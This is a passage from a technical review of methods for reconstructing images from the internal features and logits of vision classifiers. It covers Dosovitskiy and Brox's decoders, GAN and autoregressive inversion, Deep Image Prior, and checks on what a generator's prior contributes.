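The 2014 search has to be run again for every image, and its prior has to be written by hand. In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox avoided both by training a second network, a decoder, to turn codes back into images. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through AlexNet and trained the decoder to predict each photograph from its code, keeping AlexNet's weights fixed. The trained decoder reconstructs an image in a single pass, and what it has learned about photographs serves as the prior.

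The results seemed to contradict the earlier ones. The search had produced scattered and repeated parts from AlexNet's last layers, while the decoder produced blurry pictures with the right colours in roughly the right places. Whether these findings conflict depends on what a decoder's output means, which follows from the error it minimises.

### Why the decoder outputs an average

Training minimises the squared pixel error, averaged over all the photographs. Take all the natural images x that share one code, and let m be their average, with common images counting for more than rare ones. If the decoder outputs an image c for this code, its expected squared error is

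E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

This follows from writing x − c as (x − m) + (m − c) and expanding the square. The cross term, 2(m − c)·E(x − m), is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = m. The best output is therefore m, the expected pre-image. In the two-pixel example, m was (4, 4), and the first term was the error of 2 that no choice of output could remove.

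The average also shows how much of the image the code leaves undetermined. Suppose a code narrows the position of a black-and-white edge to five neighbouring places, all equally likely. Averaging the five images turns the sharp edge into a ramp that rises from black to white in steps of a fifth. A more precise code would give a shorter ramp. Similarly, if the images that share a code have many different colours at some spot, their average there is a dull grey. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore take the content of the expected pre-image as what one can confidently infer from the code, and its blur as a measure of the layer's invariance.

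A real decoder only approximates this average. It has just one training image for each code, so it can learn an average only by treating similar codes alike. The decoder may also be too small. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained another decoder for AlexNet's first fully connected layer in a follow-up paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). It had more convolutional layers but minimised the same squared error, and the pixel error fell from 51% to 46%. The code was the same, so some of the earlier blur must have come from the decoder. The amount of blur is therefore an upper limit on how much of the image the code leaves undetermined.

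### From 1,000 scores to a picture

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder for the logits turns 1,000 numbers into the 49,152 that make up a 128 × 128 colour image. It begins with three fully connected layers, rearranges the 4,096 outputs of the third into a small grid, and then doubles the grid's width five times. The weight counts in the table follow from the layer sizes.

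| Step | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 4.1 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Rearrangement | 4 × 4, 256 channels | none |
| Up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8, 256 channels | 1.6 million |
| Up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16, 128 channels | 0.8 million |
| Up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32, 64 channels | 0.2 million |
| Up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64, 32 channels | 51,200 |
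| Up-convolution 5 | 128 × 128, 3 colours | 2,400 |

An up-convolutional layer enlarges the grid by replacing each value with a 2 × 2 block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then slides 5 × 5 filters over the enlarged grid to fill the gaps with weighted sums of nearby values. The decoder also uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero.

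The decoder has about 40 million weights, two thirds as many as AlexNet, so it can store many regularities of photographs that the code doesn't contain. Training took from 15 passes through the data for the shallower decoders to 60 for the deeper ones.

Once trained, the decoder reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for the search. It also needs only examples of the features, not their derivatives, so it can work with representations that the search cannot handle. Dosovitskiy and Brox mention recordings from a real brain as one possibility.

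### Colour and brightness that the descriptors lack

Before turning to AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted three hand-designed representations: HOG, SIFT and local binary patterns (LBP). LBP compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, records which are brighter, and counts the patterns in each 16 × 16-pixel cell. A tiny change in brightness either flips a comparison or has no effect, so LBP provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

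SIFT posed a different problem because the descriptors came from scattered points in the image. The image was divided into cells of 4 × 4 pixels, and each cell that contained a point was given 133 numbers, made up of the descriptor's 128 and five more for the point's exact position, orientation and scale. Empty cells got zeros. The decoder had to rotate, scale and join the pieces. From one image with about 3,000 points, it produced a natural-looking, slightly blurry picture.

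The pixel error was 24% for HOG, 28% for SIFT and 38% for LBP. For HOG, the earlier methods provide a comparison.

| Method | Feature error | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| HOGgles | 66.2% | 61% |
| Search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 28.1% | 63% |
| Decoder (Dosovitskiy and Brox) | not reported | 24% |

The decoder has a much lower pixel error than either of the other two methods. Dosovitskiy and Brox say this is to be expected, because only their method explicitly minimises the error in the image.

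Pixel error is also a biased measure of quality, because it favors methods that average when they are uncertain, as the decoder does. In their follow-up paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes. If a reconstruction has perfect stripes but shifts them by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong by the full range from black to white. A plain grey image shows no stripes at all, but its error is half as large because every pixel is wrong by only half that range.

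Some of the decoder's advantage on HOG probably comes from information that HOG does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed all three descriptors from greyscale images but trained the decoders to produce colour ones. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas grey, including people in one image, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. The three decoders' colours typically matched even though each decoder received a different descriptor, which fits the idea that the colours came from the photographs they had all trained on. A decoder can recognise grass by its texture and output green because grass in photographs is usually green.

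More surprisingly, the decoder reconstructed dark regions as dark, even though HOG should not record brightness. HOG adds a small constant when it rescales a block of gradients, which might preserve a trace of their original strength. To check whether this explained the result, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 or by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder wasn't relying on that trace.

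They suggest three other cues. A cell with similar gradients in all directions is probably noise, while one dominant direction suggests a real edge. A run of gradients that all go from black to white suggests the image gets brighter in that direction. Finally, the decoder may recognise the content of a region and supply its usual brightness. The second cue requires combining gradients over long distances, which the decoder can do because one branch shrinks the grid of features to gather information from large regions. Another branch keeps full resolution for fine detail. They found the first branch necessary for estimating brightness well.

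### Errors from layer to layer in AlexNet

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the originals, but gradually lose fine detail in deeper layers. Quality drops sharply between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers, including the logits, still show the colours and approximate positions of objects. Those from the logits are blurry but resemble the originals.

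Dosovitskiy and Brox write that the pixel error roughly doubles at that drop. A year later, they list figures for the same method that show a smaller increase, from 35% to 51%. They also list both kinds of error for the 2014 search.

| Code from | Decoder, pixel error | Search, pixel error | Search, feature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 5 (after pooling) | 35% | 71% | 19% |
| Fully connected 6 | 51% | 80% | 19% |
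| Fully connected 7 | 56% | 82% | 16% |
| Fully connected 8 (logits) | 58% | 84% | 9% |

On this scale, a randomly chosen test image scores 100%. A stricter baseline is a decoder that ignores the code and always outputs the average of all photographs. It would score about 1/√2, or 71%, because the expected squared distance between two unrelated images is twice the expected squared distance from one image to the average. Compared with that baseline, the trained decoder removes roughly three quarters of the squared error with the code from the fifth convolution, half with the code from the first fully connected layer, and a third with the logits. The logits therefore improve the prediction of the pixels considerably, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

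The search does no better than the constant image from any of these layers. Its pictures are still informative, since they contain recognisable parts of the original in the wrong places or colours. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, observed the same thing with decoders for DETR, an object-detection network. Their reconstructions from its last stages had a larger pixel error than the mean image, which is grey and has no structure, yet they clearly showed specific objects.

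### The recoloured apple

The HOG results make the AlexNet ones harder to interpret. If a decoder can colour grass that it received in greyscale, correct colours in a reconstruction do not prove that the code contains colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed that the AlexNet decoders also have a strong prior by giving them random codes, drawing each feature separately from the values it takes on real images. Random codes for the fifth convolutional layer produced images resembling abstract art, but those for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic pictures of things that did not exist.

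To separate the two sources, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green version and a blue version. A decoder that inferred colour from shape alone would give all three apples the same colour. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate with probability 0.93, the green one as a Granny Smith apple with probability 0.99 and the blue one as a croquet ball with probability 0.96. The decoder reproduced the colour of each version from the logits alone.

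Granny Smith apples are green, so the decoder could have inferred the colour from the winning class alone. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from two altered sets of logits, one with all but the five largest of the 1,000 set to zero and one with only the five largest set to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the 995 smaller logits and little on the top five, and further images in their supplement gave the same result.

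They connect this to Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "dark knowledge", that the small probabilities of the wrong classes carry more information than the prediction itself. An apple's scores for tennis ball, lemon and fire engine could together indicate its colour even if all three classes are very unlikely. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because 995 numbers can hold much more than five. The decoder also wasn't trained on codes that are mostly zeros, which may have made the reconstructions from the top five worse. But the second version of the code shows clearly that the decoder doesn't need the winning class.

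More recent models show a similar pattern. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of simple coloured shapes and asked whether a certain object was present. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict properties of the scene from the logits for the first word of the answer. A probe using the two highest logits from Qwen3-VL-8B, in practice those for "yes" and "no", identified the object's colour with 14% accuracy, where guessing gives 12%. A probe using the few dozen highest logits reached 84%, almost the same as one using the model's best internal layer.

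Some of the questions named the object's colour, which could have helped the probe. But Fedzechkina and colleagues could also predict properties that the question didn't mention, such as size and material, and to some extent the number of objects in the background. A learned image prior can't explain these results, because a probe predicts one property and the success rate from guessing is known.

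### Which units are on, and how strongly

To find out how the fully connected layers store the image, Dosovitskiy and Brox altered the codes before decoding them. In one test, they binarised a code by replacing all its non-zero values with the same positive number, chosen to keep the code's overall length unchanged. For the logits, which can be negative, they kept the signs. Binarising preserves which units are active but discards how strongly. In another test, they set a random half of the values to zero and rescaled the rest.

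For the first fully connected layer, binarising hardly changed the reconstruction, so nearly all the information the decoder uses is in which units are active. The layer's 4,096 units can form 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ on/off patterns, which is ample capacity. Removing a random half of the units did much more damage. This surprised Dosovitskiy and Brox because AlexNet trains these layers with dropout, which switches off half the units at random so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Missing units evidently affect the classifier less than the decoder.

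Dosovitskiy and Brox found that removing a random half of the units and binarising the rest made reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers substantially worse, but removing the weaker half of the active units had only a small effect. They suggest that a unit's strength may indicate its importance, while the information about the image is in the pattern of active units.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also mixed the codes of two photographs in varying proportions, and the results differed between layers. The decoder turned mixtures from the fifth convolutional layer into one image laid over the other. For mixtures from the first fully connected layer, it produced images in which the shape of one object gradually changed into that of the other. The convolutional code still has a grid of positions, which probably explains the overlay, since a mixture contains some of each photograph's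 features at every position. The fully connected code has no such grid, so the decoder has to produce a single layout from the whole mixed code.

### What the classification training costs

AlexNet could make a reconstruction blurry in two ways. Its architecture might be unable to carry the detail, for instance because a layer has too few units, or its training might have taught it to discard the detail. To tell these apart, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder reconstructs it, with both trained together. The encoder had the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained to help the decoder reconstruct the image instead of to classify it.

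In the higher layers, the autoencoders had much lower reconstruction errors than networks inverting AlexNet's own features. Reconstructions from the fifth convolutional layer were almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were somewhat blurry, but far less so than with AlexNet's trained weights. AlexNet's architecture can therefore carry much more of the image than the trained classifier keeps in a usable form. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the gap between the two errors to estimate how much information is lost because of the classification objective.

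The estimate is probably too high. The first half of an autoencoder learns to encode information in a form that suits its decoder, but AlexNet was not trained to do this. Some of the gap may therefore be information that AlexNet keeps but this particular decoder cannot use.

The autoencoders' error was quite high even when they reconstructed from the first layer, and the best reconstructions came from the fourth. Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute the high error to the first layer's coarse sampling, which moves in steps of four pixels. When they removed the four-pixel step, the error fell considerably. The fourth layer did better than the first because a decoder for a deeper layer is itself deeper, so it can learn a better prior and make up for some of the loss.

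Rathjens and colleagues later explored the range between the autoencoder and the frozen classifier. They retrained DETR and a Vision Transformer (ViT) both to do their usual tasks and to make their features easy to decode, varying the weight on each goal. As they put less weight on decoding, the reconstructions got worse and the networks got better at detecting or classifying objects, so keeping the image recoverable competes with the task, at least for these networks.

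### The dispute over colour and position

Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that high-level features are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect. They contrast this with the 2014 search, whose reconstructions from the higher layers are sharper but, in their words, have "completely lost" colour and position. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not say in 2014 that the code itself loses colour, though their 2016 reconstructions of an abstract painting varied in colour.

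Mahendran and Vedaldi also object that a decoder may produce an "average pre-image", which they consider less useful than a sample of separate pre-images for showing what a code does not determine about an image. In their follow-up paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox accept this difference and describe the two methods as two kinds of inverse. The search reproduces the code, while the decoder reproduces the image. The two would agree if no two images had the same code.

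Dosovitskiy and Brox took the output of their larger squared-error decoder for the first fully connected layer and computed its features with AlexNet. The feature error was 79%, compared with 19% for the search. By this measure, the decoder's picture is almost as different from the original as a random photograph is, even though its colours and layout are closer to the original's. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded such a reconstruction, the pictures quickly drifted away from the original.

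The decoder shows that, among photographs, the code predicts colour and rough position well, while the search shows that images with other colours and layouts can have nearly the same code. Both can be true because the search is not limited to photographs. Its prior allows a picture made of scattered flamingo parts, but such a picture is unlikely to be in the decoder's training data and so to affect the average.

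It may also matter that the search matches the target code only approximately. Suppose the codes of two different photographs are typically 100 units apart, and recolouring an object moves its code by only 2. A search that stops 9 units from its target, the typical error for the logits, could return either colour, while a decoder trained on a million examples could still learn to use the small difference. This is unlikely to explain the apple, since its colour changed AlexNet's prediction completely, but it could apply to objects whose class does not depend on colour. The published errors are compatible with this explanation but are not a test of it.

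Averaging can also hide a real invariance. If one in a hundred of the photographs that share a code shows a blue object and the rest show a red one, the average is almost entirely red. The decoder would then output a clearly red object, even though the code is compatible with both colours. The reconstructions from the logits therefore show the typical colour and position for a code, but other photographs with the same code could differ in either.

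Sampling from the natural images that match a code, instead of averaging them, avoids this problem. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) applies this approach to small classifiers with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Samples from the fully connected layer varied in many low-level and mid-level details but kept the colours, the structure of objects and the texture of scenes. This supports the decoder's result on colour, though for much smaller networks than AlexNet.

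Two later experiments extend the apple test to transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used the same squared error to train decoders on the features of frozen SigLIP and SigLIP2 encoders. They found that they could swap red and blue in the reconstruction by applying a single orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, to the features at every position. These features therefore encode colour in a fairly simple form.

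DETR gave the opposite result. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in photographs and decoded the features at successive stages, using a chain of decoders that each undid one stage. The new colours were visible in reconstructions from DETR's early stages, faded in the middle ones and had practically disappeared by the later ones. A green stop sign was reconstructed as red, and a grey giraffe as yellow. These colours must have come from what the decoders had learned about stop signs and giraffes. In ViT, the altered colours remained visible at every stage the researchers examined. Consistent with this, recolouring whole images lowered ViT's classification accuracy but did not affect DETR's detection performance.

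## 2016 to 2021: sharper reconstructions from generative models

A decoder trained to minimise pixel error blurs any detail that the features don't determine. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox still trained a decoder but changed the error it minimised, and their reconstructions from AlexNet's upper layers were sharp. By 2021, decoders could turn a classifier's logits into pictures that might pass for the original at a quick glance. Uncertainty no longer appears as blur in these pictures, so a viewer can't see which details came from the features.

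### Three errors at once

The 2016 decoder, called the generator, minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = a·L(features) + b·L(adversarial) + c·L(pixels)

L(pixels) is the squared pixel error of the earlier decoders. To compute L(features), Dosovitskiy and Brox passed the reconstruction and the original through another network, the comparator, and added up the squared differences between the two sets of features. The comparator was usually AlexNet up to its fifth convolutional layer. Moving a blade of grass by a few pixels changes these features much less than it changes the pixels, so the generator can produce sharp grass without placing every blade correctly.

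The adversarial term comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A third network, the discriminator, learns alongside the generator to tell photographs from generated images. Here it receives the code as well as an image, and it outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The generator's penalty is −log D, which is 0.11 when D = 0.9 and 2.3 when D = 0.1.

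In the two-pixel example, the average image (4, 4) has the lowest expected pixel error, 2. But it has the wrong code and doesn't look like any real image, so both new terms penalise it. The image (3, 5) has an expected pixel error of 4, but it has the right code and looks realistic. With enough weight on the new terms, the generator will output (3, 5) or (5, 3). The choice between them is arbitrary, but the output looks as definite as if the code had determined it.

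Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms from their loss, one or two at a time, and compared the reconstructions from the first fully connected layer. The pixel term alone gives blurry images. Adding only the adversarial term makes them sharp, but they don't show the objects in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blur satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial term the images are very noisy, since many unnatural images share the features of a photograph, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had found. The pixel term matters least, since reconstructions without it are still good apart from artefacts at the borders, though training is less stable.

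The full loss gave nearly perfect reconstructions from the fifth convolutional layer. From the fully connected layers, the generator recovered colours, textures and the positions of large objects. Its reconstructions of some simple objects and landscapes were close to the originals even from the last layer. The table gives the errors on the same scale as before.

| Code from | Pixel error | Feature error |
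|---|---|---|
| Convolution 5 (after pooling) | 43% | 37% |
| Fully connected 6 | 55% | 48% |
| Fully connected 7 | 61% | 45% |
| Fully connected 8 (logits) | 63% | 29% |

The 2014 search still matches the features better at every layer, and the 2015 decoder matches the pixels better. For the first fully connected layer, the two extra terms raised pixel error by 9 points and lowered feature error by 31 points, compared with the generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on pixel error alone.

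Whether that trade is good depends on how much pixel error matters, and their striped-pattern example suggests that pixel error can be badly misleading, since plain grey scores better than perfect but shifted stripes. An experiment with autoencoders showed the same thing on real images. Autoencoders trained on pixel error had a pixel error of 15.3%, compared with 21.5% for those trained on the new loss with AlexNet as comparator, but the new loss preserved more texture. It also produced codes that were more useful for recognising objects. A simple classifier trained on these codes was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the codes learned from pixel error.

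However, the comparator also affects the reconstructions. When Dosovitskiy and Brox used a comparator that had learned to ignore colour changes, the autoencoder no longer reproduced exact colours. A wrong colour in a reconstruction can therefore come from the training loss, even when the code contains the right one.

They also fed the reconstructions back into AlexNet, generated new images from the resulting features, and repeated the cycle up to 20 times. The pictures changed little over several rounds, whereas those from the generator trained on pixel error alone had quickly drifted away. This shows that the generator and AlexNet are consistent with each other on the reconstruction. It is weaker evidence that the reconstruction matches the original, because the first round already has a feature error of 48% for the first fully connected layer, and the later rounds only preserve its result.

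The method could not produce several different images for one code. Giving the generator random noise along with the features would not be enough, because nothing in the loss makes it use the noise and the training data contain only one image for each code. Dosovitskiy and Brox left this problem open.

### Sampling pixel by pixel

In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash and colleagues addressed it by learning a probability distribution over images. Their network, a version of PixelCNN++, generates an image one value at a time, from left to right and top to bottom. Each value depends on the code h and on all the values before it:

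p(x | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | x₁, h) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, h) · …

For the code 5 in the two-pixel example, a perfect model would set the first pixel to 3 or 5 with equal probability, then always set the second to the other value. It would produce each real image half the time and never produce (4, 4).

Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the true image. These probabilities also give a lower bound on how much information the code holds about the image. The average of −log p(x | h) over test images can't fall below the true uncertainty that remains once the code is known, so subtracting it from the uncertainty about images in general gives the bound. By this measure, the small classifiers lost the most information between their two convolutional layers, although the samples began to vary visibly only at later layers. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate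 how much information lies in fine pixel detail.

The method was most useful for comparing architectures on handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated and stretched. One network used global pooling, keeping only the largest value of each channel over the whole image. Samples from its fully connected layer showed the digit in different positions but in the same style and at the same angle. A decoder trained on squared error produced a smear from the same code, too blurred to show that style and angle had survived.

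### A prior from an untrained network

Learned priors carry the habits of their training photographs into every reconstruction. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, avoided this with a generator that had never seen a photograph. They start with random weights θ and a fixed input z of random noise, and then adjust the weights for one image at a time so as to minimise

‖Φ(f(z; θ)) − Φ₀‖²

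where f(z; θ) is the image that the generator outputs. This is Mahendran and Vedaldi's search again, except that it changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels and needs no smoothness penalty.

A network with two million weights can fit almost any image, including noise, but Ulyanov and colleagues found that it still acts as a prior because it fits natural images faster. Gradient descent reproduced a natural photograph quickly but took far longer to reproduce the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. If fitting stops early enough, the result consists mostly of natural-looking structure. When they used the method to clean up a heavily compressed picture, the compression artefacts were gone after 2,400 steps but had returned by step 50,000.

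Applied to AlexNet, the method gave much clearer images than the smoothness penalty, especially from the first two fully connected layers, where many objects remained recognisable. Ulyanov and colleagues also judged the images more informative than those of the 2015 decoder, which tend toward the average. They based these judgements on example pictures, not on measured errors. The method takes minutes per image, but its images have a clear advantage as evidence because an untrained generator hasn't learned that grass is green. If it produces green grass from a code, the code probably contained the colour. The generator does have biases, such as a tendency to repeat a texture across a region. *Readout Representation* (2025) still uses this prior to invert a VGG network, and checks the prior's effect by repeating the search directly on the pixels.

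### From logits to pictures with a BigGAN generator

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, returned to the GAN approach, using newer components to reconstruct images from the hardest layer, the 1,000 logits. They estimated that a person could identify only about half of the objects in the eleven example logit reconstructions from 2016. They suspected that this was because of the generator rather than the logits.

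Their generator is a modified BigGAN, a large GAN that normally produces pictures of a requested class. It outputs images of 64 × 64 pixels and starts from 120 random numbers, the noise. The logits z enter at every stage of the generator through its normalisation layers. Each layer takes a channel's value y, subtracts the channel's average, divides by its standard deviation, and then computes

y′ = γ(z) · (normalised y) + β(z)

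Small networks calculate γ and β from the logits, so the logits control how strongly each channel contributes.

The discriminator scores an image x together with a set of logits z:

D(x, z) = (w + Wz) · Ψ(x)

Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image. The product of w and Ψ(x) measures how realistic the image looks, and the product of Wz and Ψ(x) measures how well it fits the logits. Suppose there are only two features, with w = (0.5, 0.5) and, for the given logits, Wz = (1, −1). An image with features (2, 0) scores 1 for realism and 2 for fit, for a total of 3. An image with features (0, 2) also scores 1 for realism but −2 for fit, for a total of −1. Teterwak and colleagues call this a projection discriminator, after earlier work on GANs.

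The generator is trained only to get a high score from this discriminator. Its loss has no separate pixel or feature term, although Dosovitskiy and Brox had found the feature term essential for inversion. To judge whether an image fits its logits, the discriminator has to learn roughly what the classifier computes, so it replaces the comparator. Because the loss has only one term, there are also no weights to balance.

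Teterwak and colleagues inverted three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, an Inception-V3, and an adversarially robust ResNet-152, which was trained so that small worst-case changes to the input do not alter its prediction. They also retrained the 2016 method on the robust network's logits. Four people then chose which of two reconstructions was closer to the original, with 64 images in each task.

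| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| New method or 2016 method, both on the robust ResNet | New method | 87.5% |
| Robust or standard ResNet, both with the new method | Robust | 76.5% |
| Standard ResNet or Inception, both with the new method | ResNet | 52.7% |

With 256 choices per task, chance could easily produce the last result but not the other two, though the panel had only four people.

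On LPIPS, a standard automatic measure of image similarity, the 2016 method scored slightly better than the new one (0.3092 against 0.3138), although people had rejected its pictures seven times out of eight. LPIPS compares the features that a trained network computes from two images, and lower scores mean more similar images. Teterwak and colleagues explain that the 2016 generator minimises a feature distance very similar to LPIPS, which gives it an advantage on this measure. In the other comparisons, the LPIPS rankings matched the viewers' choices, with scores of 0.3755 for the standard ResNet and 0.3881 for Inception.

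The reconstructions generally kept colours, textures and backgrounds. They lost whether the scene faced left or right, the precise positions of things, details of the surroundings and the exact number of objects, such as hockey players or dogs. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position were lost because the classifiers were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of the photographs that kept the same label. The 2014 search had also produced extra flamingos, and because the two methods use such different priors, the uncertainty about the number of objects is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

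Reconstructions of misclassified photographs were about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues infer that in these cases the network represents the image well enough but draws the boundary between classes in the wrong place.

They also changed the logits directly. Since the softmax cancels any constant added to all 1,000 logits, the classifier's training gives that constant no meaning. Yet adding one to the robust network's logits mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. To check this without the generator or any other image prior, they brightened or darkened photographs and calculated which constant would bring the logits closest to their original values. For the robust network, the constant rose steadily with brightness. The logits thus carry some information about brightness that the class probabilities lack.

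### When a detail belongs to the code

Reconstructions from Inception's logits were among the most photorealistic but also among the least accurate. For example, a red T-shirt came out purple with a different design. Teterwak and colleagues describe the Inception pictures as more stereotypical, as one would expect if the generator filled in typical details where the logits provided none.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, measured the realism of reconstructions with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones, where lower is better. Their generator scored 23.6 for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and 26.4 for the logits, so the pictures were almost equally realistic even though the logits hold far less of the image. The 2016 method scored 25.2 and 36.1 for the same two layers. As generators improve, realism becomes a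 poorer measure of how much of the image a layer keeps.

In the same study, Rombach and colleagues gave a standard ResNet-50 pictures that contained only texture, and from its features their generator produced realistic images of the corresponding class of object. The objects' shapes can't have come from the input, but anyone who saw only the reconstruction would have concluded that the input contained a whole object. The experiment still shows that the network represents a texture much as it represents the object. This similarity disappeared in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with altered textures.

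More exactly, a detail belongs to the code if it cannot change without changing the code. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this test to enlarging low-resolution images. In one scene, buildings in good condition and buildings in bad condition gave practically the same low-resolution image, so no method could determine their condition from it. In another, removing a group of houses changed the low-resolution image, so any reconstruction consistent with the original input must show something like houses there. Recolouring the apple was the same kind of test, and the logits changed with the colour. For most details in a photograph, though, it is hard to make a realistic version that differs in that detail alone, so researchers have to rely on less direct checks.

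### Checking the generator

One check is to keep the code fixed and change the noise. In Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions, new noise mostly made small changes to shape, pose, size and position. It often flipped the picture from left to right but not upside down, which fits the explanation that the training images were mirrored. The pictures varied less for the robust network than for the standard one.

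Rombach and colleagues built their method around this check. An autoencoder first compresses the image to a list of numbers that keeps nearly all of its information. An invertible network, which can run in either direction without loss, then uses the classifier's code to separate out the information the code does not determine and represent it as random numbers with a known distribution. Drawing new random numbers and running the network backwards gives new images for the same code. They applied the method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, but glasses stayed in place throughout, so FaceNet apparently encodes them as part of a person's identity.

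A detail can stay constant across samples because the code contains it or because the prior leaves no alternative, as with the green of grass. They interpret both as information in the code, which overstates what the code keeps. The glasses are more convincing evidence because many faces in the training data have none. A generator may also ignore its noise. Nash and colleagues point to an earlier GAN that needed an extra loss term to keep it from giving one fixed image per code, with no principled way to choose how much variation was right. Teterwak and colleagues note that their generator may miss subtle invariances if the discriminator hasn't learned to detect them.

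Running the reconstruction back through the classifier tests whether the added details are compatible with the code. Teterwak and colleagues did this with 500 images from 50 classes. When the robust network had classified the original correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class 54% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the standard network. For misclassified originals, the rates fell to 35% and 29.9%, although those reconstructions looked just as good. Agreement about half the time is far above chance with 1,000 classes, but the disagreements show that a reconstruction can look faithful and still differ from the original in ways that change how the classifier labels it.

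Nash and colleagues used a stricter test, which checked whether a sample's features were closer to the target features than those of the most similar training image. For the convolutional layers, they were closer on all three datasets. For the fully connected layer on small colour photographs, they were farther away. A random sample was at a distance of 0.74 and the best of ten samples at 0.58, compared with 0.53 for the nearest training image. The variation between those samples must therefore come partly from errors in the generative model, so it overstates how much the layer discards.

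This kind of test can show that a reconstruction is wrong, but passing it doesn't show that the details came from the code. The unnatural images from the 2014 search would pass easily.

Researchers can compare two networks by training a decoder for each with the same design, data and loss. The prior is then about equally strong for both, so a difference in reconstruction quality should reflect the codes. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, did this for standard and robust versions of three classifiers, using a deliberately simple decoder that mirrors the classifier's layers. They measured quality by PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error in which a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. With pixel and feature terms in the loss, reconstructions from the robust version scored higher than those from the standard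 version by 2.7 decibels for both AlexNet and VGG-16, and by 4.8 for a WideResNet trained on small images.

This agrees with the preference for the robust ResNet in the human comparison. Earlier researchers had found that searches also work better on robust networks, but a search uses the network's derivatives, and those of a robust network might simply guide it better. The trained generator of Teterwak and colleagues doesn't use those derivatives, so they conclude that the robust logits contain more information about the image. Their result shows only that this generator can extract more from robust logits, since a standard network might keep as much information in a form that is harder to decode. More robustness did not always help. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet against attacks of increasing strength, two of their three quality measures peaked at a middle setting.

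Unfamiliar images are perhaps the most informative check, because the prior contributes little when an image is unlike the generator's training data. Teterwak and colleagues used handwritten digits, clothing and other small pictures to test a classifier and generator trained only on ImageNet. The reconstructions from the robust network were substantially better than those from the standard one. Training on photographs would not lead a generator to produce a particular digit, so the digit's shape must have come from the logits.

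Failure on unfamiliar data is harder to interpret. When Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees, animals reconstructed from the robust network's logits were badly distorted, while textures such as brushwood survived fairly well. Animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, whereas textures have no fixed direction. The classifier may have failed to encode the rotated animals, or the generator may have been unable to reconstruct them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

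### The same problem with brain recordings

Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from brain scans face a severe form of the same difficulty, because their signal is weak and their generators are very strong. They translate brain activity into the features of an image model, and a generator turns those features into a picture. In recent work, the generator is a diffusion model guided by text features. Some of the controls these researchers use apply equally to artificial networks.

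Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, re-examined two such methods. They shuffled the measurements at each point of the brain across the test images, which destroyed any link between the scan and the picture the person had seen. One method had originally generated five images per scan and kept the one most similar to the target. This procedure still gave convincing reconstructions from the shuffled data. The test images fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes or tennis, and closely resembled the training images, so a few typical outputs were often good enough. On a dataset without that overlap, the methods turned simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else.

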